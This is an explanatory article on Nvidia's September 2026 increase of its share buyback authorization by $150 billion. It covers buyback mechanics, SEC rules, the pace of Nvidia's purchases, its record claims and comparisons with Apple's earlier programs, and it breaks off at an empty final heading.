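# Nvidia's $150 billion share buyback increase of September 2026

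## How a share buyback works and what an authorization commits a company to

In a share buyback, or repurchase, a company buys its own shares. This leaves fewer shares in other hands, so each of them represents a larger part of the business. Buybacks and dividends are the two usual ways for a listed company to pass cash to its owners. American companies spent more on buybacks than on dividends in 2025 for the fifth year in a row, according to the Yale law professor Jonathan Macey in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Want More Public Companies?* (2026). The American AI chip designer Nvidia raised its buyback program to $235 billion in September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026). That figure is a ceiling on spending and does not show how much Nvidia will spend or how many shares it will buy.

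### From the board's limit to a smaller share count

A buyback starts with the board of directors, which sets a limit on how much management may spend, called the authorization. The authorization does not require the company to buy anything, and the company can slow its purchases, stop them, or leave the authorization unused. The unspent part is the remaining authorization, and the board can add to it at any time. Companies often announce when they expect to finish, but this date is a forecast. They give it in fiscal years, which may not match calendar years. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027, and its fiscal 2028 ends on January 30, 2028.

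Nvidia also has supply commitments, which are obligations to buy chips, memory and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers in future. Abandoning them would break a contract, but a company can usually stop buying its own shares without breaking one, so it can cut the buyback first if cash runs short.

Companies usually fund buybacks from free cash flow, which Nvidia defines as cash from operations minus spending on property, equipment and intangible assets such as software licenses. They can also draw on savings or borrow. A company's capital return for a period is the total it spends on buybacks and dividends.

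Once the board has given permission, management chooses how to buy the shares. The simplest method is to have a broker buy them on the stock exchange in small lots over weeks or months. The sellers do not know that the company is the buyer. Management can also give the broker an advance plan that sets amounts, prices and dates, so that the purchases need no further orders. In an accelerated repurchase, the company pays a bank the whole sum at the start. The bank borrows shares from other investors and delivers most of them at once, then buys shares in the market over the following months to return to the lenders. The average market price over those months determines the total number of shares the company receives.

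The company then either cancels the shares, which is called retiring them, or holds them in its treasury. Treasury shares carry no votes, earn no dividends and don't count toward earnings per share, so while the company holds them, the effect is the same as if it had retired them. But it can reissue them later, for instance by giving them to employees.

### A worked example

Tarnbrook, a hypothetical pump maker, has 100 million shares and no debt. Its net income is $250 million a year. Its operations bring in $310 million of cash a year and it spends $60 million of that on plant and software, so its free cash flow is also $250 million. It has saved two years of free cash flow, or $500 million. If the pump business is worth $4.5 billion, the company is worth $5 billion including the cash, or $50 a share. In this example, the shares trade at that price.

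Tarnbrook's earnings per share, which are its net income divided by its number of shares, are $2.50. If analysts expect the same profit over the next 12 months, its forward earnings multiple is its $50 share price divided by expected earnings of $2.50 per share, or 20.

Tarnbrook's board now authorizes $2 billion of buybacks. In the first year, management spends the $500 million to buy 10 million shares at $50 each and retires them. Profit stays at $250 million (ignoring the lost interest on the cash), but it is now divided among 90 million shares, so earnings per share rise by 11% to $2.78 with no increase in pump sales.

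The value of a share has not changed either. The company has spent the cash, but its pump business is still worth $4.5 billion, or $50 for each of the 90 million remaining shares. The price-to-earnings multiple has fallen from 20 to 18 because a share no longer includes a claim on that cash. Applying the old multiple to the new earnings per share would give a price of $55.56, which is too high because it values the company at $5 billion, as if it still had the $500 million.

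Whether a buyback benefits the shareholders who stay depends on the price the company pays. Suppose pessimism pushes Tarnbrook's shares down to $40, though they are still worth $50. The same $500 million now buys 12.5 million shares, and the remaining 87.5 million are worth $51.43 each. The remaining holders gain $125 million, all of it from those who sold at $40. If optimism instead pushes the price up to $62.50, Tarnbrook gets only 8 million shares, and each remaining share is worth $48.91. The holders who stayed lose $100 million to those who sold.

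The same result holds for any company. Let V be the company's value including its cash, N the number of shares, C the cash it spends on the buyback and P the price it pays per share. Each remaining share is then worth (V − C) / (N − C/P). This is more than the old value per share, V/N, exactly when P is below V/N, that is, when the company pays less than its shares are worth.

Earnings per share, by contrast, rose at all three prices, even at $62.50, where they reached $2.72 but the remaining shareholders lost money. The Associated Press lists higher earnings per share among the effects of buybacks, along with support for the share price and a signal of management's confidence. The rise in earnings per share is arithmetic and doesn't show whether a buyback is good or bad. The signal is useful only if managers value their shares more accurately than the market does, which outsiders can hardly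 check at the time.

Macey takes a more favorable view of the trade on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Shareholders disagree about what a company is worth. At a price of $50, a holder who thinks a Tarnbrook share is worth $45 is glad to sell, and one who thinks it is worth $60 is glad to see the company buy. Each is better off by their own estimate, which no dividend can achieve. That seems right, but one of the two is probably wrong about the shares, and whatever that person loses, the other side gains.

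### The same cash as a dividend

Tarnbrook could instead pay out the $500 million as a dividend of $5 a share. No shares would be bought back, so the share count would stay at 100 million and earnings per share at $2.50. Each share would then be worth $45, and its holder would have $5 in cash.

| What Tarnbrook does with $500 million | Shares afterwards | Earnings per share | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
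| Keeps it | 100 million | $2.50 | $50.00 |
| Buys back at $40 | 87.5 million | $2.86 | $51.43 |
| Buys back at $50 | 90 million | $2.78 | $50.00 |
| Buys back at $62.50 | 92 million | $2.72 | $48.91 |
| Pays a dividend | 100 million | $2.50 | $45.00, plus $5.00 in cash |

An investor with 100 shares worth $5,000 has $4,500 in shares and $500 in cash after the dividend. After a buyback at $50 a share, the same investor can sell 10 shares to reach the same position, or sell none and own a slightly larger part of Tarnbrook. Before tax, a dividend and a buyback at a fair price therefore leave the investor with the same total wealth.

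An American with an ordinary taxable account owes tax on a dividend when it arrives, but owes tax on a buyback only if they sell shares, and then only on the gain. Buybacks are also more flexible. Investors tend to read a regular dividend as a promise and react badly to a cut, while a company can taper off its buybacks without attracting much attention. Macey counts both the tax treatment and the flexibility as advantages of buybacks. But the easier it is for a company to stop, the less investors can learn from an announcement about what it will do. A company can also overpay for its shares in a buyback, a risk it avoids by paying a dividend.

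Critics say buybacks take money away from employees and investment. Macey calls this false and cites research in which companies that repurchase shares tend to pay their employees more, fund pensions better and hold more cash. This doesn't show that buybacks cause those outcomes, because a very profitable company can afford all of them and buybacks too.

### New shares for employees

Many companies, especially technology companies, pay their staff partly in shares. This stock compensation raises the share count, which counteracts buybacks. Suppose Tarnbrook gives its employees 4 million new shares in the same year that it buys back 10 million at $50. Its share count falls by only 6%, to 94 million, although it bought back 10% of its shares. Earnings per share rise 6.4% to $2.66, instead of the 11% they would have risen without the new shares.

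Value per share drops to $47.87. The $2.13 lost on each of the 90 million older shares, about $191 million in all, goes to the employees as part of their pay. In effect, $200 million of the $500 million buyback offset the new shares.

Tarnbrook announced a buyback of up to $2 billion and has spent $500 million so far, and its share count has fallen by 6 million. Because the board set the limit in dollars, the number of shares the remaining $1.5 billion authorization will buy depends on the price. It would buy 30 million shares at $50 each, but only 20 million at $75.

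### The American rules

A company that buys its own shares can push up their price, and it knows more about its business than the people it buys from. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, has rules that address both problems.

Before 1982, Macey writes, companies seldom bought back shares, for fear that the SEC would sue them for manipulating the market. That year the SEC adopted Rule 10b-18, a "safe harbor". A company that keeps to its conditions is not liable for manipulation merely because of the manner, timing, price or volume of its purchases. The text of the rule, as published by the SEC (2022), contains four conditions:

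- All purchases that the company solicits on a given day must go through one broker or dealer.
- No purchase may be the opening trade of the day or fall within the last 10 minutes before the close (30 minutes for thinly traded shares).
- The price may not exceed the highest independent bid or the last independent trade, whichever is higher.
- The day's purchases may not exceed 25% of the average daily trading volume over the preceding four calendar weeks. Once a week the company may make one large block purchase instead.

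A company that misses any one of these conditions loses the protection for all its purchases that day. In one example from the SEC staff's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 10b-18* (2017), the highest bid for a share is $10.10, the last trade was at $10.15 and the lowest offer is $10.20, and the company may pay up to $10.15.

The volume condition limits the speed of a buyback. If an average of 800,000 Tarnbrook shares trade each day, Tarnbrook can buy 200,000 a day, so buying 10 million shares takes 50 trading days, or about ten weeks. The largest companies can buy far more because their shares trade in such volume that the purchases have little effect on the price. Macey reports that these companies made 51.3% of all American repurchases in the second quarter of 2025. Macey wants the SEC to loosen the rule, partly because orders that follow it are easy to recognize,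 which lets fast traders buy ahead of the company and raise its costs.

The safe harbor is voluntary, and purchases outside it are not presumed manipulative under the rule. Accelerated repurchases never qualify for it. The SEC staff treat them as private deals, and the bank's later purchases in the market are not protected either.

No safe harbor covers a company that buys while it holds material nonpublic information, meaning facts that would matter to an investor but are not yet public, such as a quarter's results before their release. Some companies therefore set blackout periods during which they do not buy. Rule 10b5-1 lets purchases continue through these periods under a plan the company adopted while it held no inside information. The plan fixes the amounts, prices and dates, or a formula for them, and the broker follows it. The company can use the plan as a defense if it is later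 accused of insider trading.

Shareholders learn of the purchases afterwards. Item 703 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for company disclosures, requires a table with a row for each month. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Purchases of equity securities by the issuer and affiliated purchasers*, the table must show the number of shares bought, the average price, the number bought under announced programs and the amount the company may still buy under those programs. Footnotes give each program's date, size and expiration date, if it has one. For most American companies, the table appears in quarterly reports. It covers only purchases, so finding the net fall in the share count requires comparing the count at the start and end of the period.

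Companies need not disclose the days on which they repurchase their shares, and typically do not, according to the SEC's *Share Repurchase Disclosure Modernization* (2022). In that document, the SEC proposed requiring companies to file a form within one business day of each purchase, as Securities Law Blog describes. As of June 2026, Item 703 still required only monthly figures.

Since the start of 2023, companies have also owed a federal excise tax of 1% on the market value of the shares they repurchase, and they cannot deduct it, according to Jones Day's *Final Treasury Regulations Significantly Limit Application of 1% Corporate Stock Buyback Tax* (2025). Shares that a company issues reduce the taxable amount, according to Bloomberg Law's *Final Regulations for Excise Tax on Repurchase of Corporate Stock* (2025). Tarnbrook, which bought $500 million of shares and issued $200 million to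 its staff, would owe 1% of $300 million, or $3 million, which is unlikely to affect its decision to buy back shares.

On November 24, 2025, the Treasury issued final regulations on the stock buyback excise tax that exempt various transactions not commonly regarded as buybacks, according to Cooley's *IRS Finalizes Regulations on Stock Buyback Excise Tax* (2025). A company's ordinary purchases of its own shares on an exchange are still taxable.

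In January 2026, the White House ordered the SEC to consider denying the Rule 10b-18 safe harbor to certain defense contractors. Lynn (2026), in *Share Repurchases Back in the Spotlight*, doubted that this would achieve much, since the contractors could still buy back shares without the safe harbor. In February, Macey still described the same four conditions for the safe harbor.

A larger change to the timing of disclosure may come from a May 2026 proposal by the SEC (2026) to let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. It was still a proposal on November 24, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms. If the SEC adopts it and leaves the purchase table in the periodic reports, shareholders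 of a company that switches could wait more than six months to learn how much of an authorization management has used.

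## The September 2026 authorization: $150 billion more, $235 billion in total

On Monday, September 28, 2026, Nvidia announced that its board had added $150 billion to its buyback authorization. Nvidia called this the largest such increase in history. About $85 billion was left from earlier authorizations, so the remaining total rose to $235 billion. The Associated Press reported that Nvidia expects to carry out the program through its fiscal 2028, but the company gave no schedule for the purchases.

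Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, attributed the company's growth to a "once-in-a-generation platform shift to AI and accelerated computing". He said that Nvidia generates enough cash to invest in that shift and also return money to shareholders, and that the authorization reflects confidence in the long term. These reasons would fit a buyback of almost any size, so they don't explain why the board added $150 billion in September, when management still had $85 billion to spend.

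### No expiration date, but an expected end

In its quarterly results of November 17, Nvidia described the increase as "without expiration", so management can use it until the money runs out or the board withdraws it. The company forecasts that the money will run out in January 2028. If Nvidia has spent only $150 billion by then, the other $85 billion will not lapse, and the company can keep buying shares without a new vote.

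Nvidia also used the phrase for a $50 billion increase in August 2024, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) adds $50 billion to its share buyback program*.

The forecast that Nvidia will "execute" the program through fiscal 2028 could mean that it will spend all $235 billion by the end of that year, or only that it will keep buying until then. The first reading seems more natural, and it would require Nvidia to buy much faster than it did in the months around the announcement.

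### How fast Nvidia would have to buy

Nvidia had $99 billion of authorization left at the end of July, as Moadel (2026), in *NVIDIA Rises 2% as Board Authorizes Record $150B Buyback Increase*, reported for the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. Together with the September announcement and the November results, that gives four readings of the remaining authorization:

| Date in 2026 | Remaining authorization |
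|---|---|
| July 26, end of the second quarter of fiscal 2027 | $99 billion |
| September 28, before the increase | $85 billion |
| September 28, after the increase | $235 billion |
| October 25, end of the third quarter | $227.3 billion |

Nvidia therefore spent about $14 billion on buybacks in the nine weeks before the announcement and about $7.7 billion in the four weeks after it. The weekly pace rose modestly, from roughly $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion, though over a short period. Buybacks for the whole quarter came to about $21.7 billion, which is consistent with the $28.1 billion Nvidia reported returning to shareholders, since about $6 billion of that was dividends.

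Nvidia's fiscal 2028 ends on January 30, 2028, about 70 weeks after the announcement. To spend $235 billion by then, Nvidia would have to spend about $3.4 billion a week, or $44 billion per 13-week quarter, twice what it spent in the third quarter, when it made the announcement. Because October purchases fell short of that rate, it would now have to average about $45 billion a quarter over the remaining weeks. If it kept buying at its third-quarter rate, about $117 billion, half of the total, would be unspent at the end of fiscal 2028.

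At the faster pace, and with dividends unchanged, Nvidia would return about $50 billion a quarter to shareholders. That is about three-fourths of its third-quarter net income of $65.3 billion.

The new authorization made little difference at first. The $85 billion left under the old one would have lasted until about September 2027 at the third-quarter rate, and until about March 2027 even at $44 billion a quarter, so the board could have waited months before adding to it. On September 28, investors mainly learned that Nvidia intended to buy faster, and the company can change that plan without disclosing the change until its next quarterly report.

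### Large in dollars, small beside Nvidia

About 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, each have a market value smaller than the $150 billion increase. That comparison comes from KSL's *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion*, a fuller version of a story by the news agency Reuters.

The sum is modest relative to Nvidia's market value. Dividing the company's quarterly net income by its earnings per share gives about 24.2 billion shares, which were worth about $5.54 trillion at $229.25, the price Moadel reported on the morning of the announcement. The $150 billion increase is 2.7% of that value, and the full $235 billion is 4.2%.

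At $229.25 a share, $235 billion would buy about 1.03 billion shares. That would raise earnings per share by about 4.4% if Nvidia issued no new shares, but shares issued to employees will reduce the effect. The increase is small compared with Nvidia's recent growth: earnings per share more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, from $1.30 to $2.70.

### Which record Nvidia set

Nvidia claimed that its $150 billion increase was the largest to a buyback authorization. Some coverage made this sound like the largest total authorization, or the largest buyback any company has carried out.

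Reuters' *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion* (2026) supports Nvidia's own claim, calling the increase the biggest ever in a repurchase program and naming Apple's $110 billion in 2024 as the previous record. The record is in dollars, not adjusted for inflation or company size.

The $235 billion is plausibly also the largest remaining authorization on record, since no company had previously added more than $110 billion at once. That is less certain, though, because a company can build up a large total through several increases, and Reuters compared only the increases. The $235 billion is the unspent part of the program, which is larger when it includes what Nvidia had already bought under earlier authorizations. The Associated Press wrote that the new money "brings its stock repurchase program to $235 billion", which could suggest that this is the size of the whole program.

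No evidence supports calling it the largest buyback carried out. The headline of AFP's *Nvidia announces record $150B share buyback* (2026) could easily give that impression, but the story says that Nvidia "authorized" the sum. As of September 28, Nvidia had spent none of the new $150 billion, and the $7.7 billion it spent over the next four weeks would have fitted within the old authorization. One heading in Moadel's article likewise says that the board is committing record capital to buybacks, although the summary at the top correctly says that an authorization only permits spending.

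### A planned dividend increase with no amount or date

Nvidia also plans to raise its quarterly dividend from 25 cents a share but did not say by how much or when, according to *Дженсен Хуанг уверен в завтрашнем дне* (2026) from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Huang had already said in June that Nvidia would increase both buybacks and the dividend over time, as MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Pledges 50% Cash Flow Return as Huang Maps Agentic AI Future* reported.

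The dividend Nvidia declared in November was still 25 cents a share, payable on December 23 to shareholders of record on December 2. The rate had been 1 cent until May, when Nvidia raised it and added $80 billion to the buyback authorization (Nvidia, 2026).

Nvidia's dividend of 25 cents a share costs it about $6 billion a quarter and pays shareholders $1 a share each year, or 0.4% of a share price of $229.25. Doubling the dividend would cost another $24 billion a year, about what Nvidia would spend on buybacks in seven weeks at the pace its forecast requires, so money is probably not the main obstacle. A higher dividend is harder to reverse than a buyback, and Nvidia has avoided committing itself so far by naming no amount or date.

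### The first day and the price of the shares

Nvidia's shares were up 0.8% in premarket trading, Reuters reported, and 2.3% later in the morning, according to the Associated Press. When Moadel wrote, shortly after 9 a.m. in New York, they were up 2%, while the rival chipmakers AMD and Broadcom were down 1% and 0.5%. A semiconductor fund was down 1%, and a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, was down 0.6%. The gap of about three percentage points between Nvidia and the chip fund supports Moadel's view that investors were reacting to the company's own news and not to news about chips in general.

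A 2% rise added more than $100 billion to Nvidia's market value. A buyback at a fair price creates no value by itself, so investors must have had some other reason to pay more. They may have expected the company's purchases to support the price, or taken the announcement as good news about future profits. Part of the move may also have had nothing to do with the buyback, since Nvidia's shares often move by 2% in a day. One morning of trading is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

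Nvidia's shares were cheap relative to their own history. The KSL version of the Reuters story, citing the financial data company LSEG, put them at about 16.5 times forward earnings. That was the lowest multiple since January 2015, compared with a 15-year average of 30.

Nvidia's multiple on the same day was about 24 if calculated from current earnings instead of forecasts. The shares were priced at $229.25, and Nvidia earned $2.39 a share in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and $2.46 in the second, a rate of $9.70 a year. The forecast-based multiple of 16.5 implies that analysts expected earnings of about $13.90 a share over the following 12 months, 43% above the rate of the first half. Comparing Nvidia's multiple with another company's, or with its own past multiples, is meaningful only if both use the same kind of earnings.

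A low multiple can mean that a share is a bargain, or that investors doubt the profits will last. Reuters reported that some analysts saw the multiple of 16.5 as a sign that the market expected profit growth to slow. In August, Nvidia's management forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, while analysts expected 40%, according to ServerNews. If management is right and demand holds up afterwards, buying at around $229 will probably turn out well for shareholders who keep their shares. But most of a share's value lies in the profits of later years, so Nvidia could meet its forecast and still have paid too much if customers cut their spending on AI after 2028.

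### Confidence, or a shortage of better uses

Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that AI data center construction would not continue at its present pace forever, but that Nvidia was signaling confidence in lasting demand. He thought the company believed it had enough cash to both invest heavily and pay shareholders. Hoffman (2026), in *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback*, made a similar point for the news site Semafor but called the plan a bet by Huang, because other large technology companies had been forced to choose between investing heavily and paying shareholders. Moadel read the increase as a statement by the board about what the shares are worth.

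Axios' *Nvidia announces a shower of cash* (2026) had already offered a less flattering interpretation in May, explaining that Wall Street tends to treat a big increase in cash returned to shareholders as a tacit admission that a company is running out of profitable places to invest.

The two interpretations can be reconciled, because a company can expect strong demand for its products and still be unable to put another $150 billion to good use in its own business. Nvidia's profits have grown very quickly, and it can spend only so much on hiring engineers or designing chips. Returning the surplus would then be sensible, and would be only weak evidence that growth is about to slow. The Axios interpretation would be more worrying if Nvidia were cutting research or turning down orders to fund its buybacks, but Huang said the company had the capacity for both investment and capital return.

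Even if Nvidia's managers know more than investors do, a buyback is a credible signal of confidence only if it would be expensive for a company whose managers don't think the shares are cheap. Buying overpriced shares is expensive, but announcing an authorization costs almost nothing. Nvidia had also published its 70% growth forecast a month earlier, so investors can have learned little new from the announcement about the company's expectations for fiscal 2028. At most, it could have made them take the forecast more seriously.

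### What happened after other buyback announcements

Economists have tested the signaling idea by following share prices after buyback announcements. The best-known study, Ikenberry, Lakonishok and Vermaelen's *Market Underreaction to Open Market Share Repurchases* (1995), examined more than 1,200 announcements by American companies from 1980 to 1990. The shares rose by an average of 3.5% around the announcement. Over the four years after it, they returned an average of 12.1% more than shares of similar companies. The economists concluded that investors had been too slow to believe the managers.

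The average differed greatly between two kinds of company. "Value" stocks, which have a low price compared with the company's book value (its assets minus its debts in the accounts), outperformed by 45.3% over the four years. "Glamour" stocks, which have a high price compared with book value, showed no such gain. The economists' explanation was that managers of value companies more often buy back shares because the shares are too cheap, while managers of glamour companies tend to have other reasons.

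By this measure Nvidia is a glamour stock, since its market value is many times its book value. The study's results for glamour stocks therefore give no reason to expect the shares to beat the market. It is fair to object that book value is a poor guide to a chip designer, whose most important assets, its designs and software, hardly appear in the accounts, and that a forward multiple of 16.5 looks more like that of a value stock. But the 1995 results do not show that a low forward multiple predicts higher returns after a buyback announcement.

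Later research weakens the case further, at least for American companies. Fu and Huang (2016), in *The Persistence of Long-Run Abnormal Returns Following Stock Repurchases and Offerings*, found that the long-term gains had disappeared for announcements made from 2003 to 2012. They linked the change to more professional investors, cheaper trading and stricter disclosure rules, all of which help share prices reflect news quickly. Manconi, Peyer and Vermaelen (2019), in *Are Buybacks Good for Long-Term Shareholder Value?*, still found average gains for companies outside the United States, both around the announcement and in the years after it. Both results may be right, since they cover different markets. For a company as closely watched as Nvidia, the American evidence is the better guide, and it suggests that any information in the announcement reached the share price within days.

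These are averages over many companies, nearly all of them far smaller than Nvidia, so they can't be used to predict what one company's shares will do. They are still a guide to how much weight to give the word "confidence". The 2.3% rise on the first morning was in line with the usual reaction to a buyback announcement, or slightly below it, and there is little reason to expect the announcement alone to lift the shares further.

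Companies usually follow through on the buybacks they announce, but not always in full. Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, estimated that within three years American companies bought on average 74% to 82% of the shares they had announced. If Nvidia spent the same proportion of its $235 billion in the 16 months it has given itself, its purchases would total $174 billion to $193 billion, or $32 billion to $36 billion a quarter. Even that would be about 50% more than it spent in the quarter when it made the announcement.

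## Apple's authorizations of 2018 and 2024, the earlier records

Before Nvidia, Apple held the record for the largest increase in a buyback authorization. Its board has authorized just over $1 trillion of buybacks since 2012, and Apple has spent about $900 billion of that, a larger share than the average American company spends of its authorizations. Apple's results give some idea of what a buyback on this scale can do for shareholders.

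### From $10 billion to $110 billion

According to The Next Web, Steve Jobs built up Apple's cash because the company had nearly gone bankrupt in the 1990s, and his successor, Tim Cook, reversed that policy. IndustryWeek's *Apple Announces Plans to Initiate Dividend and Share Repurchase Program* reported that Apple had $98 billion in March 2012, when it announced its first dividend since 1995. It also announced a $10 billion buyback over three years. Apple (2012) said the main purpose was to offset the shares it gave or sold to employees.

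Apple's board raised the buyback limit from $140 billion to $175 billion in 2016, as part of what Apple (2016) called a $250 billion capital return program, and to $210 billion a year later (Apple, 2017). These limits included what the company had already spent. By March 2018 Apple had bought $200 billion of shares, so only about $10 billion was left when the board added $100 billion that May (Apple, 2018). The remaining authorization was then about $110 billion, less than half of Nvidia's $235 billion.

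A tax law passed in December 2017 made the 2018 increase easier. Before then, Apple held much of its cash abroad and would have owed American tax on bringing it home, so its 2012 plan relied on domestic cash. The new law taxed past foreign profits once, whether or not the company brought them home, which removed most of the reason to leave the money overseas. Luca Maestri, then Apple's chief financial officer, cited this new access to the company's global cash.

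The $110 billion increase of May 2024 came in a weaker period, after quarterly revenue had fallen 4% from a year earlier. Maestri attributed the increase to confidence in the future and "the value we see in our stock", according to Apple (2024). BNN Bloomberg's *Apple's US$110 billion stock buyback plan is largest in U.S. history* (2024) reported that it was the largest American buyback announcement in records going back to 1999. Gulf News, which carried the same story, added that Apple had made the six largest such announcements. Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers thought Apple might be acknowledging that it was no longer a high-growth company that needed its cash for research or expansion.

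After the record authorization of 2024, Apple's sales grew 6% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and 15% in fiscal 2026. The authorization did not mark the start of a decline, though one company's experience is weak evidence of what such announcements usually mean. The board added $100 billion in May 2025, and Apple (2026) announced another $100 billion on April 30, 2026.

### The aim of balancing cash and debt

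In 2018 Apple said it would become "cash neutral over time", according to Six Colors (2026). Apple then had $163 billion of net cash, which is cash and marketable securities minus debt, and it aimed to bring that figure to zero. It could do so while still holding cash, since a company with $100 billion in cash and $100 billion in debt has zero net cash.

Apple did not reach its net cash neutral target. Its net cash had fallen to about $34 billion in September 2025 but was back up to $62 billion by March 2026, when the company dropped the target. Kevan Parekh, the current chief financial officer, said that Apple would now "independently evaluate cash and debt", according to MacDailyNews' *Apple officially abandons its ‘net cash neutral’ policy* (2026). *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) reported net cash of $56.8 billion in September 2026.

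Net cash therefore fell by about $106 billion in eight years, while Apple spent roughly $700 billion on buybacks. Even if the whole reduction went to buybacks, it paid for only about 15% of them. Savings and borrowing can help a company start a large program, but Apple paid for the rest of this one with cash that its business generated during those years.

### What Apple spent, year by year

The table combines the amounts in Apple's annual accounts with the increases its board approved. Each fiscal year ends in September.

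| Fiscal year | Added to authorization | Spent on buybacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $10 billion | None |
| 2013 | $50 billion | $23 billion |
| 2014 | $30 billion | $45 billion |
| 2015 | $50 billion | $35 billion |
| 2016 | $35 billion | $30 billion |
| 2017 | $35 billion | $33 billion |
| 2018 | $100 billion | $73 billion |
| 2019 | $75 billion | $67 billion |
| 2020 | $50 billion | $72 billion |
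| 2021 | $90 billion | $86 billion |
| 2022 | $90 billion | $89 billion |
| 2023 | $90 billion | $78 billion |
| 2024 | $110 billion | $95 billion |
| 2025 | $100 billion | $89 billion |
| 2026 | $100 billion | $86 billion |

Apple's board authorized $110 billion of share repurchases in May 2024. Fortune (2024) wrote that Apple had already repurchased that amount, but Apple has never spent as much in a whole year. It used the last $19.8 billion of the May 2024 program in the quarter that ended in September 2025, according to Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025). It then had $99.8 billion left under other authorizations. Adding the $100 billion authorized in April 2026 and subtracting fiscal 2026 purchases leaves about $113 billion.

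Nvidia's third-quarter purchases of $21.7 billion equal an annual rate of $87 billion, almost exactly what Apple spent in fiscal 2026. To use its $235 billion by January 2028, Nvidia would have to buy about $176 billion a year, nearly twice Apple's highest annual total.

The pace of Apple's buybacks has varied a good deal within years. Apple bought $12.3 billion of shares in the March quarter of 2026, down from $25.9 billion a year earlier, according to OpenCapital's *Share Buybacks*. Purchases were back to $24 billion by the September quarter. Like Nvidia, Apple doesn't have to buy a minimum amount. But its annual report says its share price should reflect an expectation that it will complete the program, and warns that the price may fall if it doesn't.

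### How much of the growth in earnings per share came from buybacks

Apple has split its stock twice since 2012, seven-for-one in 2014 and four-for-one in 2020. A split changes the number of shares but not the value of anyone's holding. A table that isn't adjusted for splits, such as MarketBeat's, seems to show Apple's share count jumping from 4.44 billion to 17 billion while the company was buying shares back.

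Apple had about 26.3 billion shares in September 2012, adjusted for later stock splits. By July 17, 2026, it had 14.59 billion, according to Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a fall of about 45%. Apple has spent $900 billion on buybacks, or about $77 for each share of the net reduction, including the cost of offsetting new shares for employees. Its market value was about $5.04 trillion, or roughly $345 a share, in early December 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). The buybacks have so far greatly benefited shareholders who kept their shares, at the expense of those who sold.

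Earnings per share grew because Apple earned more and divided the profit among fewer shares. The growth factor for earnings per share equals the growth factor for net income divided by the factor for the share count.

| | Fiscal 2012 | Fiscal 2026 | 2026 divided by 2012 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | $41.7 billion | $132.2 billion | 3.17 | +8.6% |
| Average share count, adjusted for splits | 26.5 billion | 14.7 billion | 0.556 | −4.1% |
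| Earnings per share, adjusted for splits | $1.58 | $8.98 | 5.70 | +13.2% |

At the 2012 share count, Apple's 2026 profit would have been $4.99 a share, so the smaller count raised earnings per share by 80%. About a third of the growth in earnings per share came from fewer shares and two-thirds from higher profit. This split uses logarithms because the two effects multiply, and the share from the lower count is log(1 / 0.556) / log(5.70) = 0.34.

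That estimate somewhat overstates the effect of the buybacks, because it assumes that Apple would have earned nothing on the money if it had kept it. At an after-tax return of 3%, $900 billion would have added $27 billion to net income in 2026. Earnings per share without the buybacks would then have been about $6.01, and the contribution of the smaller share count drops to a little under a quarter.

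The effect has also weakened over time. In the March quarter of 2018, net income rose 25% and earnings per share rose 30% (Howse, 2018, *Apple Announces Q2 FY 2018 Results*). Evans reports increases of 18.1% and 20% for fiscal 2026, so the lower share count added only about 2 percentage points. Apple spent more in 2026 than in 2018, but its shares were so much more expensive that the money bought a far smaller part of the company. Nvidia is starting its largest purchases at a market value similar to Apple's today.

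### By which measures Nvidia's increase is a record

The oil company Chevron authorized $75 billion in January 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, authorized $70 billion each spring from 2022 through 2025 and halted its buybacks in 2026. The table compares these with the increases at Apple and Nvidia, using company accounts and share prices from the time of each announcement.

| Increase in authorization | Amount | In 2026 dollars | Share of market value | Multiple of previous year's free cash flow |
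|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, September 2026 | $150 billion | $150 billion | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| Apple, May 2024 | $110 billion | $117 billion | 4.1% | 1.1 |
| Apple, May 2018 | $100 billion | $133 billion | 12% | 2.0 |
| Chevron, January 2023 | $75 billion | $84 billion | 22% | 2.0 |
| Alphabet, April 2024 | $70 billion | $75 billion | 3.6% | 1.0 |

The figures in 2026 dollars are estimates based on the US consumer price index, assuming 3% inflation in the year to September 2026. An extra point of inflation would add only $1.3 billion to Apple's 2018 figure, so Nvidia's increase is also a record after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's $150 billion is 36% above Apple's 2024 increase before the adjustment, but only about 13% above Apple's 2018 increase after it.

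Nvidia's increase is the smallest of the five relative to market value. Chevron's $75 billion authorization was eight times as large by this measure, but it had no end date, and Chevron bought only about $15 billion of shares a year in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, $75 billion lasts five years. Apple's purchases in fiscal 2018 equaled about 9% of its market value in May of that year. Nvidia will buy back only a little over 3% of its shares a year at the September price, even if it spends the full $235 billion on schedule.

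Nvidia's increase also falls short of the record as a multiple of free cash flow. That multiple overstates the increase's relative size because it uses fiscal 2026 free cash flow of $96.6 billion, and Nvidia's profits have grown sharply since then. At its third-quarter rate, Nvidia earns $150 billion in about seven months, whereas Apple's $110 billion authorization in 2024 exceeded its net income for the entire previous fiscal year.

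### The comparison analysts drew with Apple

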